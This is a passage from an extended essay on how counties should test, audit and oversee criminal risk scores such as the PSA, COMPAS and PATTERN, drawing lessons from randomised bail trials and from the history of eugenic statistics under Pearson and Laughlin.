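In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases from before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail substantially, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and even that increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. After allowing for different trends across the state, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

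Virginia gives judges risk scores for some felony sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) compares sentences before and after the state adopted the scores, and defendants on either side of a cut-off. An earlier version reports that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. These changes didn't produce a robust fall in reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

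The state had told judges that the scores were meant to lower the prison population. There was no net reduction, according to a summary of a talk by Stevenson (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021). If judges take a year off 100 sentences and add a year to 100 others, the prison population stays the same.

Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. The shoplifter gets two points for being 22, and a judge might shorten his sentence for the same reason. That judge may have predicted the risk accurately, but Kleinberg's simulation would still count the leniency as an error, because it measured decisions only by how well they matched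 the predicted outcome.

Judges also differed from each other. *Judging Risk* reports that their use of risk assessment in Virginia was "highly variable", and that a survey found them divided over whether it belonged in sentencing.

### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, which gives stronger evidence than either of these studies. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the commissioner, the court official deciding on bail, saw the PSA only if the number was even. Only the clerk knew which number was next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

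The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed them for two years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners moved modestly towards the PSA's recommendations. These are the commissioners' decisions for people who, like the shoplifter, scored 5 for new arrest.

| Decision | PSA shown | PSA hidden |
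|---|---|---|
| Release without payment | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

So in Dane County, the PSA would have made the shoplifter more likely to need cash to get out of jail. But among all defendants, 28 per cent of those whose commissioner saw the PSA were arrested or cited again before their case ended, compared with 27 per cent of the others. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant difference in violence, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness.

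They write that the PSA "simply had no effect", which is a little too strong. An interim dataset from the trial has 1,891 first arrests. With that many cases, the margin of error on the difference in new arrests would be about four percentage points, so the PSA could have lowered the rate of new arrests by three points or raised it by five. The trial is much stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

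Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they consider certain. The PSA may have been poor at identifying who would miss hearings, since released defendants with high and low scores missed them at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not the other.

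If that is right, even a clear change in decisions would barely change the results. Suppose commissioners who see the PSA impose cash bail on another 130 people in every 1,000, and bail deters 5 per cent of those people. The extra bail would then prevent six or seven arrests per 1,000 defendants. A trial would need roughly 73,000 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting this change. With a better score, commissioners could impose bail on the few people whom it deters, but only if the designers built the score to identify those people, and the PSA's designers built it to identify people at high risk.

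### Whether the score made decisions more accurate

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the interim data to test whether the PSA helped commissioners identify the people who would get into trouble if released without cash bail. Randomisation made this possible despite the problem of selective labels.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two halves, so each half should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released without bail. The commissioner sets cash bail for 300 people in each half. Of the 700 released, 140 offend in the half without the score and 130 in the half with it. The commissioner must therefore have set cash bail for ten more would-be offenders when using the score. Since the total is still 300, ten fewer people were given bail needlessly. The score has prevented 20 mistakes,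 and the researchers can work this out without knowing how many would-be offenders there were.

In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement of this kind. Commissioners who couldn't see the PSA disagreed with its recommendation in 30 per cent of cases, and those who could see it disagreed in about 25 per cent. Most overrides were more lenient than the recommendation. When commissioners saw that the PSA recommended cash bail, they still released 162 of 335 defendants without payment.

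The trial never let the PSA decide alone, so its performance without a commissioner is harder to judge. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that researchers can work out only the best and worst cases for people whom the algorithm would have accepted but the human turned down. Despite this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the commissioners did and made more mistakes overall about violence.

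That result reflects the county's matrix as well as the score. The recommendations were for cash bail in over a third of cases, while commissioners deciding without them imposed it in a quarter. A more lenient matrix might have produced better results with the same scores.

### The opposite pattern in Utah

The Utah trial, which Imai and colleagues reported in June 2026, tested the same tool with much harsher judges. When the recommendation was release without cash bail, judges who couldn't see it imposed bail in about 80 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent among judges who could. The PSA moved judges towards less bail overall in Utah, whereas in Dane County it mostly moved commissioners towards more bail for people who scored 5.

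Going by the counts in Utah, cash bail fell from about 82 to 76 per cent of all cases. Rearrests within two years were 16 per cent without the PSA and 17 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result is more encouraging than Dane County's, because about five people in every 100 avoided cash bail with no clear increase in rearrests.

Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with a new crime. Imai and colleagues calculated which decisions were better under many different weightings of these two harms. As they put more weight on the harm of cash bail, the decisions made with the PSA tended to look better. A county should choose its own weights before it sees its results.

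### Why so little of the promised gain appeared

Showing Dane County's commissioners the PSA reduced their disagreement with its recommendations by less than a fifth. If New York's judges had moved towards Kleinberg's program by the same fraction, and every changed decision contributed equally to the cut in jailing, that cut would shrink from 41.9 per cent to about 8 per cent. The real figure could be higher or lower, depending on which decisions changed.

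Judges have reasons to override a score toward harsher decisions. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*, which reports on research by the economist Alex Albright, mistakes are visible only when the decision was lenient. If a released defendant commits a crime, newspapers can name the judge, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have come to court. A formal recommendation to release may make leniency easier by giving the judge someone to share the blame with, apart from any information in the score.

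Judges may also override a score's recommendations more often for one group than another. In a 2019 paper on Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override the recommended release for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Suppose a score recommends release for 100 people in each of two groups, and judges detain 30 of the first group but only 10 of the second. Three times as many people from the first group are then in jail, even though the recommendations treated the groups alike and a validation study of the score would show no problem.

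Some overrides are justified. A judge who learns that the shoplifter was in hospital on the day of his missed hearing should give his score less weight. An assessor should ask for the number of overrides in each direction, by judge and by group, with the written reasons. If judges override mostly because of facts the score leaves out, the county may want to keep their discretion. If the overrides depend only on which judge had the case, the score has not made the court more consistent.

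### Choosing a test

A county can test a policy in several ways, and they differ in what they can rule out.

| Design | Comparison | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Cases with and without the score, chosen by chance | What showing the score changes in that court | Often too small to detect modest effects |
| Staggered adoption | Places that adopt early against places that adopt later | Effects of the whole policy, if the places were on similar paths | Early adopters may differ from late ones |
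| Before and after | One place before and after adoption | That something changed | Anything else that changed at the same time |

For example, suppose the share of hearings missed in one county falls from 30 to 25 per cent after it adopts a score. In a before-and-after study, the score would appear to have caused the whole five-point drop. If the share also falls from 28 to 25 per cent over the same period in a neighbouring county that hasn't adopted the score yet, three of the five points probably have some other cause.

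Albright (2025) lists the usual obstacles to studying bail reform. Reforms often change several things at once, many apply to everyone, leaving no comparison group, and findings from small changes may not hold for large ones. A study by Butcher, Cissner and Jensen (2026) has the first problem because New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, adopted the PSA together with diversion programmes and other reforms. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) summarises the findings as evidence that using less jail can strengthen public safety. That is encouraging for the reforms as a whole, but it doesn't show what the PSA contributed.

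Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* also acknowledges that the PSA's effect was hard to separate from other influences. Judges in the North Carolina county followed the matrix 61 per cent of the time. Arnold Ventures paid for the PSA's development, so it deserves credit for acknowledging this difficulty.

A randomised trial can understate a score's effect if seeing the score in some cases changes how judges decide the others. A commissioner who sees the PSA in half of his cases may learn which facts raise the score and start using them in the other half, making his decisions in the two halves more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and the Dane County data to examine how far responses like this can shift a trial's estimate. One remedy is to randomise whole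 courtrooms or weeks instead of single cases, though this takes more cases to reach the same precision.

Whatever design the county chooses, it should report results for each six-month period. Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits, and an average over several years would hide that. A county that tested its score only in the first six months might keep paying for it after the benefit had disappeared.

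### The comparison with unaided judges

Defenders of risk scores object that critics hold the scores to a standard no judge could meet. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the New York simulation, argues that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge may treat similar cases differently from day to day. He also argues that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. On this view, a score's errors matter only in comparison with the errors judges make without it.

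A risk score should be compared with judges' decisions made without it, but critics often leave this comparison out. Someone who reports that 60 per cent of the people a score labels high risk are never rearrested should also report how many of the people judges detain by intuition would not have been rearrested if released. A score with serious faults could still be an improvement on judges' intuition.

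Defenders of risk scores also need to show that judges decide better with a score, not just that they decide badly without one. When Dane County's commissioners were compared with and without the PSA, they were about as accurate either way. In Utah, judges used less cash bail when they had it. So a county whose judges detain nearly everyone may gain more from a score than one whose judges already release most people. A county can check its own records to see how often its judges detain people before it buys a score.

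Consistency could be a benefit even if arrests don't change, since two people with the same record should not be treated differently because of which judge was on duty. A county can check this by measuring how much detention rates vary between judges for people with the same score, before and after it adopts the tool. If some judges follow the score and others ignore it, as in Virginia, those differences could grow.

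A county with money for one reform should also compare the score with other reforms it could buy, not just with an unaided judge. Text reminders in New York cut missed hearings by about a fifth without anyone having to predict who would miss court, while the PSA made no detectable difference to missed hearings in Dane County.

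## Check who can inspect the score and stop its use

A county can find a serious error in its score and keep using the score. Critics of eugenic statistics found errors far more often than they got policies corrected.

### The letters of 1922

In May 1922, Pearson described his and Moul's study of Jewish immigrant children in a talk at Jews' College in London, three years before they published it. Delzell and Poliak trace the response in the Jewish Chronicle. E. I. Spiers wrote that the study suffered from "over-localization", because it covered only a fragment of the immigrant children. Samuel Dainow questioned whether anyone could use intelligence scales on children who didn't speak English at home. The following year, Rabbi S. Levy politely cleared Pearson and Moul of anti-Jewish prejudice but suggested that their minds had found what they were eagerly looking for.

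In 1922, L. G. Bowman, the headmaster who had let the researchers into the Jews' Free School, also disputed their claims and said he had not known that the study concerned immigration policy. Bowman was probably the only critic who could have stopped the study, by refusing permission, but he had granted it more than ten years earlier without knowing what the data were for. Delzell and Poliak found no sign that anyone had asked the parents or the children.

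Pearson published the study in 1925 in the *Annals of Eugenics*, a journal he edited and had just founded. Delzell and Poliak doubt that any independent reviewer read it before publication. A reviewer might have asked about the siblings in the sample, or pointed out that Spiers had already objected to relying on one school. The biologist S. J. Holmes reviewed the journal favourably and defended Pearson and Moul against the charge of prejudice.

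Pearson printed many of his counts, so in that respect his study was more open than some commercial risk scores. But nobody could make him answer the letters before he published.

### Laughlin's quotas

In the United States, eugenicists gave their statistics directly to lawmakers. Harry Laughlin ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York State under Charles Davenport. After he testified to a House committee in 1920, its chairman, Albert Johnson, appointed him its "expert eugenics agent". According to Lombardo's *Eugenics Laws Restricting Immigration*, the post gave him free postage for his surveys, and the Government Printing Office published his results.

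Laughlin presented his main analysis to the committee in November 1922. Mezzano (2009), in *'Not the Race of Dante'*, gives his figures for Italians, which show how the method worked:

1. The 1910 census counted 1,343,123 people born in Italy, or 1.46 per cent of the population.
2. Laughlin therefore allowed Italians 1.46 per cent of the 84,106 inmates in 93 institutions, or about 1,228 people. He called this their quota.
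3. The institutions reported 1,938 Italian inmates, about 158 per cent of the quota.

He read the excess as a sign of bad heredity, and told the committee that such handicaps were "inherent in the blood".

### What the reanalyses corrected

Joseph Gillman, who taught business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, criticised Laughlin's prison figures in 1924. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) describes his objections. Laughlin had not adjusted for age or sex, although most prisoners and many immigrants were young men. He had compared a 1921 count of inmates with a 1910 count of the population, which missed several later years of heavy immigration. More prisons had also replied from the north-east, where European immigrants were concentrated, than from any other region.

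Each of these faults can produce an excess of prisoners in a group whose members are no more likely than anyone else to go to prison. The figures here are invented, except for the ratio of men to women in prison, which was about twelve to one.

| Fault | Example | Apparent share of quota |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for sex | Men are 12 times as likely as women to be in prison, and make up 65% of the group but 50% of the population | 125% |
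| Old census | The group grew from 1.0% to 1.3% of the population after the census | 130% |
| Uneven replies | The north-east has 30% of the population but half of the inmates surveyed, and 70% of the group live there | 138% |

If all three faults applied independently to the same group, the group would appear to fill about 225 per cent of its quota. The example doesn't show how much of the real Italian excess came from these faults, but all three would have tended to make recent immigrants look worse.

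Laughlin had noticed the problem with the census. He argued that it takes time for new arrivals to be arrested and imprisoned, so using the 1920 census would have made immigrants look too law-abiding. That worry is reasonable, but he should have shown the results with both censuses. He also reported the margins of error on his percentages, but Gillman complained that he ignored them in his conclusions.

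Rufus Lutz told the committee about another fault. Laughlin had surveyed only public institutions, although richer and longer-established families could put a relative in a private one. Johnson replied that there had been no time to survey more. John Box, another committee member, responded by attacking Lutz's credibility.

In 1921 Congress had limited immigration from each country to 3 per cent of the people from that country counted in the 1910 census. Johnson now wanted to use the 1890 census, taken before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. Herbert Spencer Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University, criticised Laughlin's evidence in a magazine article in December 1923, and in January 1924 he gave the committee his own calculation of what the change would do. He estimated that the country would admit fewer immigrants who were criminal, tuberculous or feeble-minded,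 but more who were insane, epileptic or dependent on charity, and that the total across these groups would stay about the same. If he was right, the eugenic argument for using the 1890 census, that it would keep out "defectives", was wrong.

Gillman showed that Laughlin's comparison was unsound, and Jennings showed that the proposed law would miss its stated aim. A county needs both kinds of criticism, because a policy may not follow from the figures cited for it, even when they are accurate.

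### Why the Immigration Act passed anyway

The committee gave Jennings only a short time to speak. In March 1924, Laughlin told the committee that Jennings had come to "the same main biological conclusion" as he had. Mezzano calls this claim a gross distortion. Laughlin added that critics who had done no field studies could hardly expect anyone to take them seriously.

In *H. Laughlin's letter to I. Fisher*, written on 11 April with the bill before the House, Laughlin (1924) told the economist Irving Fisher that he had answered every criticism that "seemed to have any basis of fact". He had made some changes, including new tables that left out Black Americans, but he alone decided which objections had a basis in fact. He added that his critics favoured open immigration, while supporters of restriction had found "considerable ammunition" in his papers. Even if both points were true, they had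 no bearing on whether he should have adjusted for age and sex.

Better statistics would probably not have changed the outcome. Congress had adopted quotas in May 1921, eighteen months before Laughlin presented his analysis. The House report on that bill cited unemployment, a housing shortage and fear of disease as well as the supposed defects of immigrants. By December 1923, Johnson could count on ten of the committee's seventeen members to vote for restriction. He wrote to an ally that two new seats would probably have to go to opponents, so that nobody could say the committee was "absolutely packed".

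Johnson also belonged to a private eugenics committee, with Laughlin as secretary, that was campaigning for the use of the 1890 census. The committee openly stated in its draft report that the change would cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Aleš Hrdlička, a Smithsonian anthropologist, asked the group to remove his name because its recommendations were "more of a political than scientific nature". His departure changed nothing because the group could publish without him.

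Public opinion didn't help the critics either. Mezzano's *The Progressive Origins of Eugenics Critics* (2005) argues that popular writers such as Madison Grant had more authority with the public than scientists did, because they made heredity sound simple. Jennings had to say that heredity and surroundings work together in ways nobody fully understood, which was accurate but hard to put simply.

Members of Congress must have known about the objections. Adolph Sabath, who had emigrated from Bohemia, told the House that the racial theory behind the bill was pseudoscience, and John O'Connor of New York called Laughlin's report "the greatest joke book" of the session. The House passed the bill by a large majority. According to Lombardo, the Act reduced southern and eastern Europe's share of the quotas from 45 per cent to 15 per cent, and the quota system lasted until 1965.

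Laughlin's office closed much sooner because it depended on one funder. The Carnegie Institution of Washington sent scientists to inspect the Eugenics Record Office in the 1930s. Allen quotes their finding that its records were "extremely little used" and that the office was spending heavily on a "futile system" for indexing them. Carnegie stopped the funding at the end of 1939. Davenport's retirement and Laughlin's poor health also contributed, but unlike Gillman and Jennings, these inspectors reported to someone who could close the office.

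### Heron's attack on American data

Much of what was wrong at the Eugenics Record Office had been public knowledge since 1913, when David Heron of Pearson's laboratory published a 62-page attack on its work. If a single recessive gene caused mental defect, as Davenport and his colleagues claimed, two affected parents should have only affected children. According to the Legacies of Eugenics project, Heron found that 10 of 112 such children in one set of their data were exceptions, as were 15 of 22 in another. The office had told its field-workers to "make a special search" for the relatives the theory required. Its tables also contradicted themselves, listing people who had "died early" as having married and produced twelve children.

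Heron checked whether the records contradicted each other and whether the results fitted the theory, and a reviewer could check a risk score the same way today. *The failure of a scientific critique* (Spencer and Paul, 1998) concludes that Heron and Pearson identified most of the errors for which these American eugenicists are now notorious, but that their objections had very little impact. One likely reason is that Pearson's laboratory had been quarrelling with Mendelian geneticists for years, so Davenport's supporters could dismiss the criticism as part of that dispute. The laboratory also had no control over the American office's money or staff.

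Heron said he had the highest hopes for eugenics and feared that careless work would put it "outside the pale of true science". His pamphlet was one of twelve in *Questions of the Day and of the Fray*, a series that Pearson created mainly to answer critics and rebuke opponents, and for which Pearson wrote ten of the pamphlets. Heron accused the Americans of collecting data with a bias towards one theory. Twelve years later, the head of his own laboratory called the pupils of a single school a fair random sample. The laboratory's staff plainly knew how to find such faults, but they looked harder for them in other people's work. When a vendor publishes a sharp critique of a rival's score, a county shouldn't assume that the vendor has examined its own score as carefully.

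### *State v. Loomis*

Gillman and Heron could work from published tables, but Eric Loomis had much less information about his risk score. Wisconsin prosecutors charged him in connection with a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the tool's inputs as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see it.

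The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's due process claim because he had his scores and could check the facts that went into them, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court said that a score must not determine a sentence. It also ordered written warnings in future reports containing COMPAS scores, including that the developer keeps the method secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.

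A judge can't tell from the warnings how careful to be. A judge who learns that a score may be wrong for local defendants still doesn't know whether "high risk" means a 30 or a 60 per cent chance of a new offence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself had struggled to understand how COMPAS worked. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

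To challenge a score, a person needs to know how much each input counts as well as whether it is correct. The shoplifter's lawyer can work out how much the missed hearing raised his PSA score, because the points are public. The law professor Rebecca Wexler has described how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form after a parole board turned him down. He couldn't prove how much the mistake mattered, because he didn't know how many points that answer carried.

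Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Building and testing a score costs money, and a competitor could copy a published formula almost for free. Some tools also rely on interviews, and people who knew the weights could shade their answers. This second reason doesn't apply to a score built only from records, because knowing the weights doesn't let people change their age or past convictions. Courts already handle commercial secrets by letting a party's expert inspect them under an order not to disclose them. A developer can also keep a formula secret and still release counts of how many people received each score and how many of them were later arrested.

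### Auditing a score from the outside

In 2016, ProPublica compared the COMPAS tool's errors between groups without access to its formula. Its journalists used Florida's public records law to obtain the scores of more than 18,000 people from the Broward County sheriff. They matched names and dates of birth to court records to see who had been charged again, then published the data and their code. But these records did not show why a particular defendant had received his score.

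Publishing the data also let others check ProPublica's own work. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that the journalists had kept some people who reoffended but had less than two years of follow-up, while dropping people with equally short follow-up who had not reoffended. This raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 per cent. The error had less effect on the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. Laughlin's mismatched dates were a similar mistake, and outsiders caught both because the researchers had shown their working.

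An audit like ProPublica's depends on local law and luck. The journalists could do theirs only because the sheriff had the scores in a usable form and the court records were public. They could not have done it in a county that seals its court records or doesn't store its scores.

### What changed after errors in PATTERN

The US federal prison system has a better arrangement. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to build a tool for estimating which prisoners would reoffend. The department uses the tool, called PATTERN, to help decide who can use credits from prison programmes to leave early. The Act also requires the department to review and revalidate the tool every year and publish the results.

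Critics' public comments soon led the department to change the score. In January 2020, it dropped two inputs: the person's age at first arrest or conviction, and whether he had reported to prison voluntarily. Only someone a judge had left free could report voluntarily, so the second input had counted an earlier court decision for or against him.

Outside researchers working on the required reviews then found mistakes in how PATTERN coded and scored prisoners' records. NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 people were in the wrong risk category. The department introduced a corrected version that year and changed some of the cut-offs between categories. The researchers also found that PATTERN predicted too much reoffending for some racial groups and too little for others, and the correction did not remove all those differences.

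The department had already published the points for each answer, but finding the scoring errors required access to prisoners' records. The law also set a deadline for PATTERN's next review, and the department could change the tool. Laughlin's critics had no review deadline and no department that could change his statistics. Even so, PATTERN's errors lasted long enough to misclassify some prisoners when they might have qualified to leave early, and correcting the errors later could not give back the extra time they may have served.

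### What the law requires

American rules vary by state. Idaho's disclosure law, passed in 2019, is the strongest. It lets the public inspect the records used to build and validate a pretrial tool, gives defendants the right to see the calculations behind their own scores, and stops developers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. California requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the studies. Idaho's law would have helped a defendant like Loomis at a bail hearing, but neither law covers a score used only at sentencing.

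Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime when the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. A program that inferred a criminal disposition from someone's psychology, as eugenic criminologists hoped to do, would probably break this rule. The ban doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

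Most reoffending scores count past convictions and leave the decision to an official, so they are more likely to fall into the Act's "high-risk" category. Their developers must use suitable data, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as policing and justice, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Older summaries of the Act may give the wrong date, so an assessor should check the text in force.

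The Act might not cover a simple points scale. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer outputs from its inputs, and a developer could argue that adding up nine fixed items involves no inference. A county official who wants the Act's protections should write them into the contract, so that they apply whether or not the tool legally counts as an AI system.

### A working list

The best time to ask for these four things is before buying the score, when the county can still refuse it.

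1. **Access to the data.** The contract should let independent researchers link scores to outcomes, and let a defendant's expert see how the tool produced his score. The county will have to pay staff to prepare the records and protect people's privacy, since a file of names, scores and arrests could cost someone a job. Researchers can usually work with coded identities. If the developer insists on secrecy, the expert can inspect the formula under a court order. A developer who refuses even that is asking the county to jail people for reasons it can't examine.

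2. **A named person who must answer objections.** This person should not work for the developer, should reply in writing by a fixed deadline, and should have the power to suspend the score. Laughlin chose which objections to his own work deserved an answer, and Canadian prison officials closed Jeffrey Ewert's complaint with a promise of research that they never completed. The post costs a salary, and some objections will waste time. The official can group similar complaints and publish one answer to all of them.

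3. **A date for revalidation.** If nobody has completed the study by that date, the county should stop using the score until somebody does. Yearly reviews catch mistakes sooner, but a small county may have too few cases to learn much in a year and might do better to pool its data with similar neighbours. A deadline only forces a decision and can't make it a good one. The 1921 immigration quotas were a temporary measure due to expire in mid-1924, and Congress replaced them with harsher ones.

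4. **A result that would end use.** Suppose a county detains people with a score of 5 because it believes that about 40 per cent of them would otherwise be rearrested. It could commit itself to stop if the rate is clearly below 30 per cent. With 400 released people in the study, a recorded rate of about 25 per cent or less would meet that test, because the margin of error would then lie entirely below 30. With only 100 people, the rate would have to be about 21 per cent or less, so a county with few cases could keep a bad score for years. It can avoid this by reversing the burden and keeping the score only while the evidence shows that the rate is above 30 per cent. The price is that it will sometimes give up a score that was working, and it needs to decide in advance how its judges will make these decisions without one.

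## Decide what can be kept when the conclusions are rejected

When a county stops using a risk score, its courts still have to make bail and sentencing decisions, and some of the score's data and software may be worth keeping. British statisticians also had to choose what to keep when eugenics fell out of favour, and they kept nearly all of their methods.

### How statistics left the eugenics department

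When Pearson retired in 1933, University College London (UCL) divided his Department of Applied Statistics. R. A. Fisher took the chair of eugenics, and Pearson's son Egon took over statistics. In 1936 the widow of Pearson's close collaborator, the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, left UCL money for a chair of biometry. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane was the first to hold it.

Magnello (1999), in *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics*, takes the division as a sign that Pearson had been doing more kinds of work than one person could manage. The historian Joe Cain's *Karl Pearson praised Hitler and Nazi Race Hygiene* attributes it more specifically to Egon, who wanted nothing to do with his father's eugenics and insisted on a formal separation, though both explanations could be right.

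Pearson had not changed his mind. At a dinner in his honour in April 1934, he suggested that eugenics might reach its high point under Hitler, and described Germany's plans as "a vast experiment". Cain thinks he was a fringe voice at the college by then. Haldane attacked German eugenics in print, and Geoffrey Morant, who had spent years studying skulls under Pearson, criticised German claims about an Aryan race.

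Fisher, an even better statistician, took the new chair of eugenics. He had read a paper on heredity to Cambridge's student eugenics society in 1911, and according to *Statistics, evolutionary biology and eugenics* he argued for eugenics in the Eugenics Review between 1914 and 1919. He remained a eugenicist while researchers in farming, medicine and psychology took up his methods. One of those methods, assigning treatments at random, lets a county test whether its risk score works. The Dane County trial used it and found no clear benefit from the PSA.

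Fisher left UCL in 1943. His successor, Lionel Penrose, discussed forced sterilisation to eliminate harmful genes in his 1946 inaugural lecture and said that "only a lunatic would advocate such a procedure". Penrose removed eugenics from the laboratory's research programme and ended its long association with the Eugenics Society. The Annals of Eugenics became the Annals of Human Genetics in 1954, 21 years after Pearson retired, and the word "eugenics" was later dropped from the chair's title too.

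Sear (2021), in *Demography and the rise, apparent fall, and resurgence of eugenics*, writes that demographers largely rejected eugenic thinking after the Second World War, but that it never entirely left universities and is now returning to mainstream academic discussion. Berlivet (2025), in *What's Bred in the Bone …*, notes that historians have been exploring continuities between eugenics and medical genetics. Clayton's Nautilus essay reports that UCL officials learned in 2018 that "race scientists" had been holding an annual conference on intelligence at the college for four years.

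### Hogben's objection

Lancelot Hogben, a zoologist at the London School of Economics, attacked the science of eugenics while Fisher's reputation was still growing. *The Statistical Cloud of Race* (Woodard, 2025) describes how their correspondence in the early 1930s turned into a lasting rift. Fisher wanted to work out how much of the variation in a trait came from genes. Hogben replied that genes and surroundings act together while an organism develops, so their effects can't simply be added up. He had seen this in his own experiments exposing fruit flies to heat at different stages of growth.

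Suppose two strains of fly both have eyes with 200 facets when they grow up in a cool room. In a warm room, one strain has 180 facets and the other has 100. Heredity accounts for the whole 80-facet difference in the warm room, but the strains don't differ in the cool room. A researcher who worked only in the warm room could correctly report a strong hereditary effect, but anyone who used that result to predict the difference between the strains in a cooler room would be wrong.

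The same problem limits a risk score. Its rates describe what happened under one county's conditions, which the county may be about to change.

Hogben did not reject statistics. His book on its history separates four uses of probability: handling errors of measurement, describing large masses such as the molecules in a gas, exploring patterns in populations, and judging how far evidence should change our minds. Success in one use doesn't prove that the mathematics is suitable for another. Hogben also spent some time trying to develop a left-wing form of eugenics, so even the best-informed critic of eugenics wanted to keep part of it.

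### How closely the two had been joined

Donald MacKenzie, whose account of Karl Pearson's coefficient is discussed above, thought eugenics had shaped the mathematics itself. He based this on comparing the technical papers of Galton, Karl Pearson and Fisher with their politics and social position. If he was right, Egon Pearson may have kept some of that influence in his work when he left.

Galton fits this account fairly well. Astronomers had treated errors as a nuisance to remove, but he wrote that they "were the very things I wanted to preserve and to know about". Someone who hopes to breed from exceptional people needs to know how people vary. But Edwards points out that Darwin's theory also relied on variation, so an interest in natural history could have led Galton to study it too.

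MacKenzie conceded that eugenics generally did not explain what was new in Fisher's statistical theory. Edwards suggests that part of it arose from a dispute over a journal article. In 1916 Pearson rejected a note by Fisher and invited him to defend a rival method instead. Fisher's 1922 paper on the foundations of statistics was probably his answer.

Magnello studied letters, laboratory reports and floor plans, and she concludes that Pearson's biometric and eugenic work had very little in common. The Drapers' Company, a London guild, funded the Biometric Laboratory for about thirty years. The Eugenics Laboratory, which was funded with Galton's money, relied mainly on family pedigrees and on death rates of the kind insurers use. Pearson's work on fitting curves to lopsided data came out of his collaboration with Weldon. He took on the eugenics office reluctantly, and told Galton in 1906 that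 he didn't want to seem to be carrying everything "into the biometric vortex".

Pearson's 49 papers on eugenics presumably make up 9 per cent of his publications, not the 0.09 per cent she gives, which would mean that he wrote more than 54,000. Nine per cent is a small share but not a negligible one.

Magnello is more convincing about where the mathematics came from than about what Pearson did with it. In 1910 Pearson compared correlation coefficients to argue that heredity mattered far more than environment, and she agrees that he relied on them too heavily. He and Moul used correlations again to argue about immigration. The course slides *Week 04 Statistics and eugenics* quote a 1912 lecture in which he said that showing how Darwinism applies to human problems had for many years been the "raison d'etre" of his statistical work. The lecture had "eugenics" in its title, which suggests he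 was interested in directing natural selection in people, not only in studying it.

Louçã (2009), in *Emancipation through interaction*, draws mostly on the British debates to argue that eugenics gave modern statistics its impetus and its institutions, and that ideas from biology later helped statistics separate from eugenics. Magnello's own evidence supports the claim about institutions, because Galton's bequest allowed Pearson to give up teaching undergraduates and spend his time on statistical theory.

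Louçã's claim about biology is harder to accept without qualification. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* reports that in 1910 the president of the Eugenics Education Society told geneticists and statisticians that eugenics needed both. Fisher was an outstanding geneticist as well as a statistician, and he stayed a eugenicist. Biology gave Hogben good arguments against eugenics, but he was also a socialist who hated class prejudice, which gave him a strong reason to look for such arguments.

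Louçã probably has the best account overall, but none of the three accounts gives statisticians today a reason to stop using correlation. Even if MacKenzie were right about every coefficient, anyone could still calculate one without sharing Pearson's aims.

### Taking a risk score apart

Correlation could be separated from eugenics fairly cleanly because it doesn't include a policy. Galton's 0.8 for forearms and height can't be used to recommend anything until somebody adds a goal. A risk score is different because other people have already made several decisions by the time it reaches the judge. *Racializing Algorithms*, a law review article, describes how developers choose the data, the factors, how to weight them and the categories, which are the main parts of the shoplifter's score.

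| Part | In the shoplifter's case | What somebody had to decide |
|---|---|---|
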